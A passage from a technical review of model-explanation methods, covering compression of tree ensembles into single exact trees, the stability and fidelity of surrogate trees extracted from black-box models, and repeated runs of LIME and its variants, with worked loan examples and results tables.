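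|---|---|---|---|
| Single C4.5 tree | 11.50% | not reported | not reported |
| Bagging | 9.50% | many trees | not applicable |
| CMM | 10.97% | 29.7 | 24.7% |
| CTC | 11.16% | 18.4 | 38.7% |

On these averages, CMM kept about a quarter of bagging's gain, and it did worse than a single C4.5 tree on six of the 11 datasets. More than half of its net improvement came from one dataset, on types of glass. Gurrutxaga and colleagues chose the number of bagged trees for each dataset by the lowest error, which somewhat favored bagging and made its gain harder for CMM to match. But that doesn't explain why CMM had higher error than single trees on six datasets.

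The last column measures stability. Gurrutxaga and colleagues counted the splits two trees share, at the same level and with the same variable and division, and divided by the size of the trees. On a heart-disease dataset, CMM's trees averaged 34.5 splits, but two runs shared only 1.6 of them, so compression did not produce nearly the same tree each time. Domingos reports that CMM improved on the stability of single runs. These findings can both hold, because the later test compared CMM with CTC and did not measure the stability of single C4.5 trees.

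Consolidated Tree Construction (CTC) uses voting to decide the tree's structure instead of its outputs. At every node, it selects a split for each resample of the data, then applies the most common split to all of them. This builds a single tree from the start, so no compression is needed. On average, CTC's trees were smaller and more stable than CMM's, and the difference in error was not statistically significant.

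### Choosing a member of the ensemble

Another way to compress an ensemble is to select one of its trees. In *From Ensemble Methods To Comprehensible Models*, Ferri, Hernández-Orallo and Ramírez-Quintana chose the tree whose labels best matched the ensemble's on randomly generated inputs. Their ensembles stored alternative splits at many nodes, so a single structure could contain millions of trees.

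On 13 datasets, the first tree found had an average accuracy of 82.4%, the ensemble 85.5% and the selected tree 83.8%, so selection kept about 45% of the ensemble's gain. The selected tree's accuracy depended heavily on the number of invented inputs. With only ten, it was 63.6%, far below that of the first tree, because ten inputs are too few to distinguish good candidates from bad ones reliably. With 1,000 it was 82.9%, and beyond 10,000 it stopped improving.

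Ferri and colleagues generated each artificial input by copying each variable's value from a separately chosen training case. This takes little computation but can produce impossible cases. They also suggested replacing the ensemble with a neural network, which would turn their method into an ordinary surrogate extractor.

### Three one-split trees written as one

CMM only approximates the vote. To see what an exact copy requires, suppose three one-split trees vote on loan applications. One approves applicants with high income, another those with high savings, and the third those with low debt. The majority approves anyone with at least two of these advantages, which is the same rule as the loan network's in the G-REX example.

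Attaching every tree in full to the leaves of the one before gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 leaves. Two of the last splits are unnecessary, because once income and savings agree, debt cannot change the majority. The smallest exact tree is therefore:

- High income
  - High savings: approve
  - Low savings: approve if debt is low, reject if it is high
- Low income
  - High savings: approve if debt is low, reject if it is high
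  - Low savings: reject

The tree has five splits and six leaves. No smaller tree works because, whichever variable comes first, each of its two branches still depends on both other variables and needs at least three leaves.

The smallest tree has six leaves, and there are 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 versions of it, because any of the three variables can come first and each branch can then test the other two in either order. All 12 compute the same function, but one may look like a policy about income and another like a policy about debt. The phrase "at least two of three advantages" is shorter than any of them and shows that the variables matter equally.

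The exact tree grows quickly as more one-split trees on different variables join the vote:

| One-split trees in the vote | Leaves in the separate trees | Leaves after attaching every tree in full | Leaves in the smallest exact tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| 5 | 10 | 32 | 20 |
| 7 | 14 | 128 | 70 |
| 11 | 22 | 2,048 | 924 |

A vote of trees that differ only in their thresholds can be easy to compress. If three trees approve applicants whose income exceeds 30,000, 40,000 and 50,000, the majority approves everyone above 40,000. A tree with one split and two leaves reproduces that vote exactly, and would do so for 11 or 101 such trees. The size of the exact tree therefore depends heavily on how the members differ, and members that rely on different variables can make it unreadable.

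### Finding the smallest exact tree

In 1996 Breiman and Shang used the name "born-again tree" for a single tree that replaces a more complicated predictor. *Unboxing Tree Ensembles for interpretability* (2023) quotes their problem as finding the tree that best represents a given prediction function under a given probability distribution of inputs. Their solution, similar to CMM, was to create a dataset with an ensemble and train a tree on it.

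In *Born-Again Tree Ensembles*, Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer (2020) set the stricter goal of finding the smallest tree that gives the same label as the ensemble for every possible input. Size can mean either the tree's depth (the largest number of splits on any path) or its number of leaves.

Their method begins by collecting every threshold that occurs in the ensemble. These thresholds cut the space of inputs into box-shaped cells. Inside a cell no tree changes its answer, so the vote is constant, and the smallest exact tree never needs a threshold that the ensemble lacks. A block of neighbouring cells is called a region. The smallest depth D for a region R follows from the depths of smaller regions:

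D(R) = 0 if the vote is the same throughout R

D(R) = 1 + the smallest value, over all splits of R, of max(D(left part), D(right part)) otherwise

The loan example has eight cells. Among applicants with high income, the vote approves anyone who has high savings or low debt. Among those with low income, it approves only applicants who have both. Each of these regions needs a tree of depth 2, so a tree that starts with income has depth 1 + 2 = 3. Starting with savings or debt gives the same depth, so 3 is the smallest possible. To minimise leaves instead, the algorithm adds the leaf counts of the two parts, here 3 + 3 = 6.

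This technique is dynamic programming, which solves each subproblem once and stores the answer. It saves work because different sequences of splits often lead to the same region. The loan example has 27 regions, but eight variables with five thresholds each give about 38 billion.

A region never needs a deeper tree than a larger region that contains it, and Vidal and colleagues use this to avoid examining most regions. As a threshold moves to the right, the left part grows and its required depth never falls, while the right part shrinks and its required depth never rises. A binary search can therefore find the best threshold for each variable. This shortcut works for depth but not for the number of leaves.

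Vidal and colleagues prove that finding the smallest exact tree is NP-hard by reducing 3-SAT, a classic hard problem, to it. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list, where each clause requires at least one of three conditions to hold. For k clauses, they construct k trees that each return "true" when one clause holds, and add k − 1 trees that always return "false". The majority is "true" only if all k clauses hold. If no choice of values achieves this, the smallest exact tree is a single leaf marked "false". A fast method for finding the smallest exact tree would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly. By the same argument, even checking whether a given tree matches the ensemble everywhere is NP-hard.

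Many practical problems can be solved even though the worst case is hard. Vidal and Ferry note that solvers for one broad class of such optimisation problems have become between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s, through better algorithms and hardware. In the 2020 experiments, minimising the number of leaves took under 20 seconds on average for five of six datasets and about 23 minutes for the other. Running time grew exponentially with the number of input variables. A faster variant still matches the ensemble on every input but does not guarantee the smallest tree, and its trees had about 20% more leaves on average.

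### How large exact trees are on real data

Vidal and colleagues trained forests of ten trees with at most eight leaves each, after sorting every continuous variable into ten bins. They repeated this on ten overlapping training sets per dataset. The table gives the average number of leaves when the algorithm minimised that number.

| Dataset | Records | All ten trees together | Smallest exact tree | After pruning |
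|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 683 | 61.1 | 890.1 | 23.1 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 6,907 | 46.7 | 37.1 | 11.4 |
| FICO (credit) | 10,459 | 47.3 | 39.2 | 12.0 |
| HTRU2 (pulsars) | 17,898 | 42.6 | 11.9 | 6.4 |
| Pima (diabetes) | 768 | 53.7 | 169.7 | 30.7 |
| Seeds | 210 | 55.7 | 214.6 | 14.2 |

These trees have far fewer leaves than the billion that ten eight-leaf trees could in theory produce. The exact tree has fewer leaves than the forest on the three large datasets, but 3 to 15 times as many on the three small ones, where a person could hardly read it as one explanation. J. Ross Quinlan, who developed C4.5, had found the same problem when he merged small ensembles. Ferri and colleagues quote him as saying that "the tree is so large that it conveys no insight".

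Sample size probably explains part of the difference between the datasets. Vidal and colleagues found that their algorithm ran faster when they trained the forest on more records, because its trees then varied less and used fewer distinct thresholds. Surrogates trained on a very large query sample should also compress into a smaller exact tree. However, they would disagree less, so combining them would improve fidelity less.

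Most of the leaves describe regions without training records. Some of these regions cover impossible cases, such as pregnant men, and others cover rare ones. The forest still returns a label there, and an exact tree has to reproduce it. Vidal and colleagues therefore removed every split that had no training record on one side. On the breast cancer data, this cut the tree from 890 leaves to 23.

The pruned tree still matches the forest on all training records, but no longer on every possible input. Average test accuracy fell only slightly, from 80.4% to 80.3%. On the breast cancer dataset it fell from 95.3% to 94.3%, so the pruned trees and the forests must have disagreed on at least 1% of test cases.

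### When the members are themselves surrogates

If the voting trees or rule sets are surrogates of a neural network, compression can lose fidelity a second time. Let f be the network's label for an input, v the vote's label and c the compressed model's label. Whenever c differs from f, either v differs from f or c differs from v, so

share of inputs with c ≠ f ≤ share with v ≠ f + share with c ≠ v

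Suppose the vote agrees with the network on 92% of inputs, and the compressed model agrees with the vote on 95%. The compressed model's fidelity to the network is then at least 87%. With two classes, it can reach 97%, but only if every disagreement with the vote corrects one of the vote's errors. An analyst who reports 95% as the explanation's fidelity has measured agreement with the vote, not with the network. Exact compilation makes the compressed model match the vote on every input, so it still disagrees with the network on 8% of them.

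CMM's 60% refers to accuracy on true labels. If the same proportion held for fidelity, and a single rule set matched the network on 85% of inputs while the vote matched it on 90%, the compressed rule set would match it on 88% and be two to six times as long as the single rule set.

CMM relies on the vote to label invented inputs because, in prediction, nobody knows their true labels and the vote is the best substitute available. That reason mostly disappears with surrogates, since the analyst can usually query the network itself and train a single rule set on its labels, which avoids the vote's errors. None of these experiments compares compression with such a rule set of equal length, because their ensembles were not explaining a network.

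Compression also adds a source of variation. Two analysts who start from the same vote but generate different artificial inputs can end up with different rule sets, because the last step is a single run of the same unstable learner. For numerical outputs, the variance from compression adds to the variance of the average. If one surrogate's output has a variance of 0.03, the average of ten independent surrogates has a variance of 0.003. If compression introduces no bias but adds a variance of 0.01, the final output has a variance of 0.013, more than four times that of the average. A larger artificial sample reduces the added variance but usually produces a longer rule set.

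Exact compilation needs no artificial sample, so two compressions of the same vote can differ only if several trees tie for smallest. A new ensemble can still give a very different tree. On the breast cancer data, the smallest exact tree had from 321 to 1,717 leaves across the ten training sets, although any two of these sets shared most of their records.

A compressed model that returns only labels also discards the size of the majority. In the loan example, an applicant with two advantages is approved by two votes to one and an applicant with three is approved unanimously, but the six-leaf tree returns only "approve" for both. A tree that also reported the vote count would need all eight leaves. With 11 one-split trees, it would need all 2,048 leaves instead of 924.

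Compressing a vote of surrogates, rather than extracting one model directly from the network, makes more sense when the analyst can no longer query the network, for example because a company has withdrawn the system or charges too much for each query. The stored surrogates can then label as many new inputs as the analyst wants. Exact compilation also guarantees that the single model matches the surrogates' vote on every input, whereas direct extraction usually cannot guarantee such a match with a neural network. The compiled model may still differ from the network.

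## Decision trees extracted repeatedly: a larger sample in place of a vote

Compressing an ensemble's vote into one tree still relies on a single run of an unstable learner. Several research groups have instead tried to stabilise the learner by sampling more inputs until a rerun would very probably make the same choices. This produces a single tree without the need to combine several.

### How one close choice changes a whole tree

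Most tree learners are greedy. They choose the best-scoring split for the top of the tree, divide the inputs, and repeat the process on each part without revising earlier choices. A common score is the Gini index. For one group of inputs, it equals 1 minus the sum of the squared class shares, so it is 0 when the target model gives every input in the group the same label. A split's score is the average Gini index of its two groups, weighted by size, and lower is better.

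Suppose half of all loan applicants have high income and half have high savings. The target model approves 80% of applicants with high income and 20% of those with low income. For savings, the figures are 79% and 21%. Income is the better first split because its Gini index is lower, at 0.3200 compared with 0.3318 for savings. But if 20% of applicants are high on one variable and low on the other, the gap between the two indices, measured on 1,000 queries, has a standard error of about 0.017, which is larger than the true gap of 0.0118. About 24% of extraction runs will therefore split on savings first.

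A different first split changes everything below it, because the learner chooses each later split on a different group of applicants. The same happens on a smaller scale when only the threshold moves. Lu and Lee (2025), in *Knowledge Distillation Decision Tree for Unravelling Black-Box Machine Learning Models*, describe how variation in one threshold spreads to the groups below it and grows from level to level, until a lower node may switch to another variable. Weak signals add to this instability. *Stabilizing the Splits through Minimax Decision Trees* (2025) explains that greedy learners then favour cuts near the edge of a group, because the few inputs beyond such a cut can have an unusual average by chance.

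Trees with different structures can still return similar outputs. *Decomposing Observational Multiplicity in Decision Trees* (2026) splits the variation in a tree's predictions into a part due to its leaf values and a part due to its structure, and proves that the structural part vanishes if the structure settles as the sample grows. But steadier predictions do not imply a steadier structure. *Is Model Instability just Noise to be Tolerated* (2026) compared 20 trees per dataset and found settings that cut the spread of prediction errors by 22% but hardly changed how similar the trees' structures were. Those trees learned from a few dozen labelled examples, not from a target model.

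### Fresh inputs at every node

TREPAN draws new inputs at every node so that the lower splits do not run short of data. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017) measured how much a similar approach improves stability.

The extraction method first fits a mixture of Gaussian distributions to the training inputs. To split a node, it restricts this mixture to the region defined by the path to that node, draws n inputs from it, and runs the target model on each. The older born-again method of Breiman and Shang draws from the whole distribution and discards inputs that do not reach the node, so few remain for deep nodes.

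Bastani and colleagues used both methods on a random forest that predicts diabetes risk from 384 variables. They extracted ten trees with each method and measured the similarity of every pair as the share of corresponding nodes at which both trees use the same variable and threshold.

| Inputs (n) | Active sampling | Born-again method |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| 20,000 | 0.67 | 0.25 |

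Active sampling draws n inputs for every node, so a tree with 15 splits and n = 2,000 uses about 30,000 queries. If n is the whole sample for the born-again method, the two columns compare unequal query budgets. But ten times as many inputs barely helped the born-again method, which suggests that the location of the inputs matters. Even in the most stable setting, a third of the nodes differed between extractions. In a user study, Bastani and colleagues showed graduate students one randomly chosen tree extracted from this forest, and another draw could have given them a partly different explanation of the forest.

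Active sampling also improved fidelity. For classifiers, Bastani and colleagues measured fidelity with the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged cases that are correct with the share of relevant cases found, treating the target model's labels as correct. On the diabetes forest and on a controller that balances a pole on a cart, their trees were more faithful than born-again trees and ordinary trees at every size tested. They credit active sampling with reducing overfitting in the larger trees. Their trees also beat CART, a standard tree learner, in all twelve further comparisons. The margins ranged from 0.970 against 0.967 for a forest that diagnoses skin diseases to 0.900 against 0.818 for one trained on prostate cancer data.

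They also prove that the extracted tree approaches what they call the exact greedy tree, the one a greedy learner would grow from unlimited data. The proof assumes no two splits tie exactly. It guarantees that the two trees' outputs will agree on nearly all inputs, but does not bound how far the exact greedy tree is from the target model.

### Testing a split before making it

Bastani and colleagues fix n in advance, which gives easy splits more inputs than necessary and close ones too few. Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018), in *Approximation Trees*, set the sample size separately at each node:

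1. Draw an initial batch of inputs that reach the node and run the target model on them.
2. Score the candidate splits and find the leader.
3. For each rival, estimate the chance that a fresh sample of the same size would rank it above the leader.
4. Add up these chances. If the total is below a tolerance α, make the split. If not, enlarge the sample and test again.
5. On reaching a cap on the sample size, accept the current leader.

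The candidate thresholds lie halfway between neighbouring values in the original training data, so every run chooses from the same list.

For a single rival, let d be its measured Gini index minus the leader's, and let σ²/n be the variance of that gap when n inputs are used. A fresh sample would give a second gap with the same variance, so the difference between the two gaps has a variance of 2σ²/n. The test statistic is therefore

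z = d√n / (σ√2)

and the chance of a reversal, p, is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds z. To bring p down to α, z has to reach the corresponding value z_α, which is 1.28 for α = 0.1. Because z grows with the square root of n, the required sample size is

n′ = n × (z_α / z)²

Suppose the analyst in the loan example draws 1,000 inputs and measures exactly the true gap, d = 0.0118. Since σ is about 0.527, z = 0.50, and a fresh sample would put savings first with probability p = 31%. The formula then gives a new sample size of about 6,600. If two weaker rivals have chances of 5% and 1%, the total is 37%. Zhou, Zhou and Hooker use that total in place of p, which lowers z to 0.34 and raises the required sample to about 14,600. In practice, the first measured gap is often far from the true one, so the procedure usually has to enlarge the sample several times.

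The test needs far more inputs when the competing split is closer. If savings separated the applicants by 79.9% and 20.1%, the gap would be 0.0012 and the test would require about 660,000 inputs for this one split. With a cap of 500,000, the learner would stop early, leaving a 13% chance that the next run produces a different split.

### How often the same tree came back

Zhou, Zhou and Hooker trained a random forest on each of eight datasets and extracted 100 trees of six layers from each forest, with α = 0.1 and a cap of 500,000 inputs per split. They also grew 100 trees per forest from a single sample nine times the size of the training set. They counted two trees as the same only if every split used the same variable and threshold.

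| Dataset | Fixed sample: different trees | Fixed sample: runs with the commonest tree | Tested splits: different trees | Tested splits: runs with the commonest tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression questionnaire | 100 | 1 | 6 | 86 |
| Breast cancer | 99 | 2 | 6 | 69 |
| Cars | 70 | 7 | 41 | 13 |
| Climate model crashes | 100 | 1 | 4 | 86 |
| Abalone | 93 | 4 | 14 | 26 |
| Heart-rate recordings | 100 | 1 | 9 | 68 |
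| Red wine | 100 | 1 | 26 | 18 |
| White wine | 100 | 1 | 25 | 30 |

A six-layer tree has up to 31 splits. If each independently had a 10% chance of changing, only about 4% of runs (0.9³¹) would reproduce a given tree. The actual rate was higher on all eight datasets, partly because adding up the rival splits' chances of being chosen overstates the risk of a change.

Testing each split requires a very large number of queries. At 500,000 inputs per split, one tree could take 15.5 million, whereas the fixed sample for the depression questionnaire had 4,500. The table therefore does not show that testing beats a fixed sample of the same size, and Zhou, Zhou and Hooker expect that a fixed sample large enough to match theirs at every node would do about as well. The test does provide a way to find out how many inputs each split needs. Some splits for the questionnaire reached the cap, probably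 because many of its 88 questions are almost equally informative. Even in a simulation with five variables and a true function close to a tree, all 100 runs gave the same structure only when the cap was a million.

The additional queries did not make the trees more faithful. In the simulation, the extracted trees agreed with the forest on about 95% of inputs, whatever the cap. On the real datasets, six-layer trees agreed with their forests about 80% of the time, with no significant difference between tested splits and a fixed sample. The journal version of *Approximation trees* (2024) reports that fidelity stayed the same when the cap changed. It also reports that a higher cap makes trees extracted from a small neural network more reproducible, so the method does not require the target to be a forest.

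Extracting a tree with high fidelity can take far fewer queries than extracting the same tree structure each time. *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (Ozaki, Confalonieri and colleagues, 2024) extends a classical bound on sample size to trees that make a few errors on their sample. The original bound implies, with 95% confidence, that any tree from a set of a billion candidates that matches the target model on all of 475 random inputs has a fidelity of at least 95%. But hundreds of quite different trees might pass that check.

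### Testing whole trees instead of splits

Zhou, Xu and Hooker (2022), in *A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation*, apply the same kind of test to complete surrogates. They train 100 candidate trees, each on its own generated sample, and group together trees that use the same variables in the same positions, even if the thresholds differ. On a fresh sample, they find the most faithful tree in each group and compare the best of these with the others. If the chances of a reversal, summed over these comparisons, exceed 5%, they enlarge the sample and generate new candidates. The method trains many trees, as an ensemble does, but presents only the best one to the reader.

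The test requires only each candidate's average loss, so it also works for short rule lists and for formulas produced by evolutionary search. Zhou, Xu and Hooker ran the whole procedure 100 times on random forests for two medical datasets, with a tree depth of three and a cap of 100,000 inputs. The table shows how often the most common structure appeared.

| Dataset | Surrogate | Sample of 1,000 | With testing |
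|---|---|---|---|
| Mammographic Mass | Tree | 44% | 100% |
| Mammographic Mass | Rule list | 21% | 94% |
| Mammographic Mass | Formula | 66% | 83% |
| Breast Cancer | Tree | 11% | 94% |
| Breast Cancer | Rule list | 33% | 100% |
| Breast Cancer | Formula | 48% | 95% |

They also ran the 2018 approximation trees 100 times on each dataset. On Mammographic Mass, one structure appeared in 80% of runs and another in the remaining 20%. On Breast Cancer, the most common structure appeared in only 14% of runs. Zhou, Xu and Hooker suspect that building the trees step by step causes this instability. Each split depends on the ones before it, so testing each node separately controls the overall risk of a change less well than testing the finished tree once. They make the same point about S-LIME, a related method for local linear explanations.

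That is probably only part of the cause. A tree of depth three has seven splits, and if each had a 5% chance of changing, about 70% of runs (0.95⁷) would still agree. Many splits must have reached the cap while still nearly tied. The cap was a fifth of the one used in 2018, when approximation trees returned the same structure in 69 of 100 runs on breast cancer data, even with deeper trees and a stricter definition of "same". Near-ties are also likely in this dataset because it records the radius, perimeter and area of cell nuclei. The generic method chose a tree that starts with the radius in 94% of runs and one that starts with the perimeter in another 5%. If nuclei are roughly round, splitting on either measurement divides the cases in almost the same way, so readers learn little about the forest from a stable choice between them.

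The generic method also stops helping once trees grow deep enough. On the Breast Cancer dataset, testing added no visible stability at a depth of seven, because too many different trees fit the forest almost equally well and the required sample became infeasibly large. Zhou, Xu and Hooker also tried generating each variable independently of the others. This made trees of depth three more stable, since unusual inputs help distinguish candidate trees, but they note that the differences may occur at combinations of values that are unlikely in practice. They report how often each tree structure recurred but do not report how closely the selected trees matched the forest.

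### The error that remains

A larger sample and a vote both reduce variation, but a vote can also remove some of the error caused by limiting each tree's size. In the earlier example with three output levels, averaging the two best two-leaf trees cuts the error from 0.0417 to 0.0104. Making the learner pick the same one of those trees every time leaves the error at 0.0417.

Zhou, Zhou and Hooker found signs of such leftover error on real data. When the target is a random forest, they can estimate how much its predictions would vary with other training data, and use this to test whether the differences inside a leaf exceed noise. In a simulation where a single split was the right answer, the test supported that split in 497 of 500 runs and never supported a second. On the depression questionnaire and a dataset about reoffending, the test was still detecting differences beyond noise when the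 trees reached their maximum depth. The questionnaire tree still matched the forest for 90% of patients using at most five questions, and a doctor may find that trade-off worthwhile.

Part of the remaining error can come from greedy splitting, which a vote may not fix either. Suppose a model approves applicants who have either a mortgage or a car loan but not both, and that half of all applicants have a mortgage and, independently, half have a car loan. Neither variable alone helps predict the decision. If living in a certain district matches the decision for 60% of applicants, whatever loans they have, a greedy learner splits on the district first. After that, no single split improves the score, so it stops at a fidelity of 60%, although a tree with three splits on the two loans would match the model exactly. A larger sample only makes the poor first choice more certain, and a vote over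 many such trees would stay at 60%.

This is an extreme case, but greedy choices are most doubtful at the top of a tree. *Near Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (2025) examined large sets of nearly optimal trees and found that the share of greedy splits generally rises towards the leaves. Good trees therefore depart from the greedy choice most often at the splits readers see first. A better search would help more here than additional queries. Vidal and Ferry point out that existing solvers for optimal trees can use the target model's outputs as labels, which would give the most faithful tree of a given size on the query sample.

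### Recent tests of fidelity and repeatability

Lu and Lee use a vote to choose the split at each node of the tree. They draw about 100 separate samples, find the best split on each, and keep the most common variable and threshold. In a simulation with nine such splits, the same variable came out best in every draw for eight splits and in 97% of draws for the ninth. Merging the samples would use the queries more efficiently. When two candidate splits are close, voting takes about 57% more queries (a factor of π/2) to reach the same reliability, because it ignores how clearly each sample favours its best split.

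Lu and Lee stabilise only the few splits at the top that people will read, and grow large ordinary subtrees below. On Boston house prices, the whole tree had a mean squared error of 14.9 on test data, against 10.9 for the forest it imitates and 24.9 for a tree trained directly on the data. These figures measure accuracy and include the subtrees that nobody reads. The readable splits accounted for about three quarters of the tree's total reduction in error. Lu and Lee also regard exact ties as harmless because tied splits are equivalent. That is true of their scores, but a reader who learns that the important threshold is 1/3 will understand the model differently from one who learns that it is 2/3.

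*Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) directly compares a single tree with a voting forest, both trained to imitate a neural network that chooses switching actions for a power grid. The single tree, with 100 leaves, picked the network's preferred action in 78.3% of test states. The forest of 100 trees, with about 190,000 nodes in total, did so in only 63.3%. The training labels were three random draws per state from the network's action probabilities, so labels for the same state could conflict. The forest probably blurred these conflicting labels, while the small tree kept to the most common action. Using the network's preferred action as the label would have removed the conflict. Each of the forest's trees was also nearly ten times as large as the single tree, so the result does not isolate the effect of voting.

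Other recent trees are too large for any of these methods to stabilise. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) describes trees that imitate neural controllers, with fidelity measured on 20,000 held-out cases. The trees have about 1,800 splits at a depth of 15 and 4,200 at a depth of 20. Trees of this size are too large for a person to read as a whole, although a computer can verify their properties.

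Most studies that report both fidelity and repeatability concern surrogates other than trees that describe a whole model. *φ-Table* (2025) refitted linear surrogates on 50 resamples and found some with stable coefficients but only moderate fidelity, while *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* measures both for small trees around single inputs. For whole-model trees, the 2024 version of *Approximation trees* still appears to be the most direct test. Analysts can make a similar check on their own models with the software package Trustee. Its sample code extracts a tree from a forest with ten stability iterations, returns the tree and an agreement score, and then reports fidelity separately.

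## Local linear explanations averaged over repeated runs

LIME fits a linear formula around a single input, and repeated runs on that input often give different formulas. If every run uses the same variables, averaging the formulas produces another of the same length, whereas averaging several trees produces a larger tree. If each run chooses its own variables, the average can be longer than any of the original formulas. Whether the average is more faithful than a single run depends on how much of LIME's error is random.

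### How LIME explains one prediction

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) to explain single predictions of any classifier. Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025), in *Which LIME should I trust?*, counted more than 21,000 papers that had cited it by January 2025. The method has six steps:

1. Break the input into components a person can recognise, such as the words of a text, the columns of a table or the patches of an image.
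2. Make n perturbed copies of the input, each with a random set of components removed or replaced.
3. Run the target model on every copy.
4. Give each copy the weight exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood.
5. Select K components with the lasso, a form of regression that sets many coefficients to exactly zero.
6. Fit a linear formula over those K components by weighted least squares.

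The coefficients are the explanation. In one example, a classifier separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME showed that, for one post, the classifier relied on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from the message headers and are unrelated to religion.

Ribeiro and colleagues expected the weights in step 4 to make LIME "fairly robust to sampling noise". They also warned that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the target model is highly non-linear even close to the input. Later work has confirmed the warning but found settings in which the weights cause most of the noise.

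### Averaging when the variables are fixed

Suppose first that every run uses the same variables, as in LIME's default set-up for images, which skips step 5 and keeps every patch. An analyst could average M runs of n perturbations, or put all M × n perturbations into one run. Let βₘ be the coefficients from run m, and let Aₘ be the matrix of weighted sums of products of the variables in that run, which measures how much information the run holds about each coefficient. The single large run gives

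β = (A₁ + … + A_M)⁻¹ (A₁β₁ + … + A_Mβ_M)

This is an average of the M runs, weighted toward runs with more information. If n is much larger than the number of variables, the matrices are nearly equal and the result is close to the plain average. Both methods need the same number of queries, so the only advantage of separate runs is that the analyst can see how much they differ.

Averaging the runs and pooling their perturbations can give different results when LIME adds a ridge penalty, which pulls all coefficients towards zero. For a single variable with true coefficient b, the penalised estimate is about b × S/(S + λ), where S is the total weighted variance of the variable among the perturbations and λ is the strength of the penalty. If S and λ are both 1, each run's estimate is about half of b, and so is the average of ten runs, because every run has the same shrinkage. Pooling the perturbations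 from all ten runs raises S to 10, so the estimate is about 10/11 of b.

### The formula that more perturbations approach

As n grows, the coefficients settle on a limit, for which Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, derived an exact expression. It is simplest when the neighbourhood is so wide that all copies have equal weight:

coefficient of patch j = 2 × (mean output with patch j present − mean output overall)

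Half of the copies contain the patch, so this equals the mean output with the patch minus the mean output without it. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) identifies this limit as the Banzhaf value, a measure of voting power from game theory. Apart from the effect of the penalty, an average of many long runs and a single very long run both approach that value.

The limit can still describe the target model poorly. Suppose a model returns 1 if p particular patches are all present and 0 otherwise. Each of those patches then gets a coefficient of 1/2^(p−1), and Garreau and Mardaoui found values close to this in five runs of 1,000 perturbations on a handwritten digit. For p = 2, the best linear formula is −0.25 + 0.5z₁ + 0.5z₂, where zᵢ is 1 if patch i is present and 0 if it is absent. This formula is off by 0.25 on every combination, so its mean squared error is 0.0625.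 The model's output has a variance of 0.1875, so the fidelity (R²) is 0.67. In general, R² is p/(2^p − 1).

| Patches the model needs | Coefficient of each | R² of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 0.0625 | 0.16 |

These fidelities assume unlimited perturbations, so averaging cannot raise them.

### Three runs that select different variables

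If each run selects its own variables, the averaged formula can contain more variables than the formula from any single run. For example, if an analyst runs LIME three times on one loan application and lets each run keep three variables, the average can contain up to nine.

| Variable | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| Debt | −0.20 | −0.22 | −0.18 | −0.20 |
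| Age | 0.06 | – | – | 0.02 |
| Savings | – | 0.09 | – | 0.03 |
| Years in job | – | – | 0.06 | 0.02 |

The average has five variables, while each run has three. If the runs had no variables in common, it would have nine. The small coefficients are also hard to interpret. Savings has a coefficient of 0.09 in the run that selected it and counts as zero in the other two, so its average is 0.03. A variable that every run selected with a coefficient of 0.03 would have the same average.

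The analyst can pool the perturbations from all the runs and select three variables once, instead of averaging the coefficients and then dropping the smallest. This takes the same queries.

### S-LIME: enough perturbations to repeat the selection

A larger pool makes the selection more repeatable, but the analyst has to know how large to make it. *S-LIME* (Zhou, Hooker and Wang, 2021) adapts the test used to build approximation trees, which enlarges the sample until a rerun would probably choose the same split. The lasso adds variables one at a time, choosing the one most correlated with the remaining error. S-LIME tests the gap between the two highest correlations. If a rerun could too easily reverse their order, it generates more perturbations and restarts the selection, up to a cap.

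Zhou and colleagues measured stability with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of variables two runs share by the number that appear in at least one of them. Runs 1 and 2 of the loan example share two of four variables, so their index is 0.5. The table shows the average index over all pairs of 20 runs, for the first variable selected, the first two, and so on. The breast cancer model is a random forest. The sepsis model is a recurrent neural network that reads 25 measurements at each of 24 time steps, so LIME has 600 variables to choose from.

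| Variables compared | Breast cancer: LIME | S-LIME | Sepsis, patient 1: LIME | S-LIME | Sepsis, patient 2: LIME | S-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.31 | 1.00 |
| First 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| First 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.19 | 1.00 |
| First 4 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.96 |
| First 5 | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.26 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.78 |

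On the breast cancer case, LIME always found the same top two variables, but about a quarter of runs must have reversed their order. On the sepsis cases, two LIME runs typically shared only about two of their five variables. An average of all 20 runs could have contained up to 100 variables, while S-LIME kept five.

LIME used 1,000 perturbations in these comparisons, while S-LIME could use up to 10,000 on the breast cancer data and 100,000 on the sepsis data. As with approximation trees, the table therefore doesn't show that the test beats a fixed run of the same length. Zhou and colleagues also caution that a linear formula with a few variables may not suit a recurrent network, however stable the formula is.

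### GLIME: why small neighbourhoods need so many perturbations

LIME can be unstable even without selection. In *GLIME*, Tan, Tian and Li (2023) used LIME to explain predictions on 100 ImageNet photographs, with ten random seeds each, and compared the 20 most important patches across seeds. With σ = 0.25, the Jaccard index was about 0.4, even with more than 2,000 perturbations.

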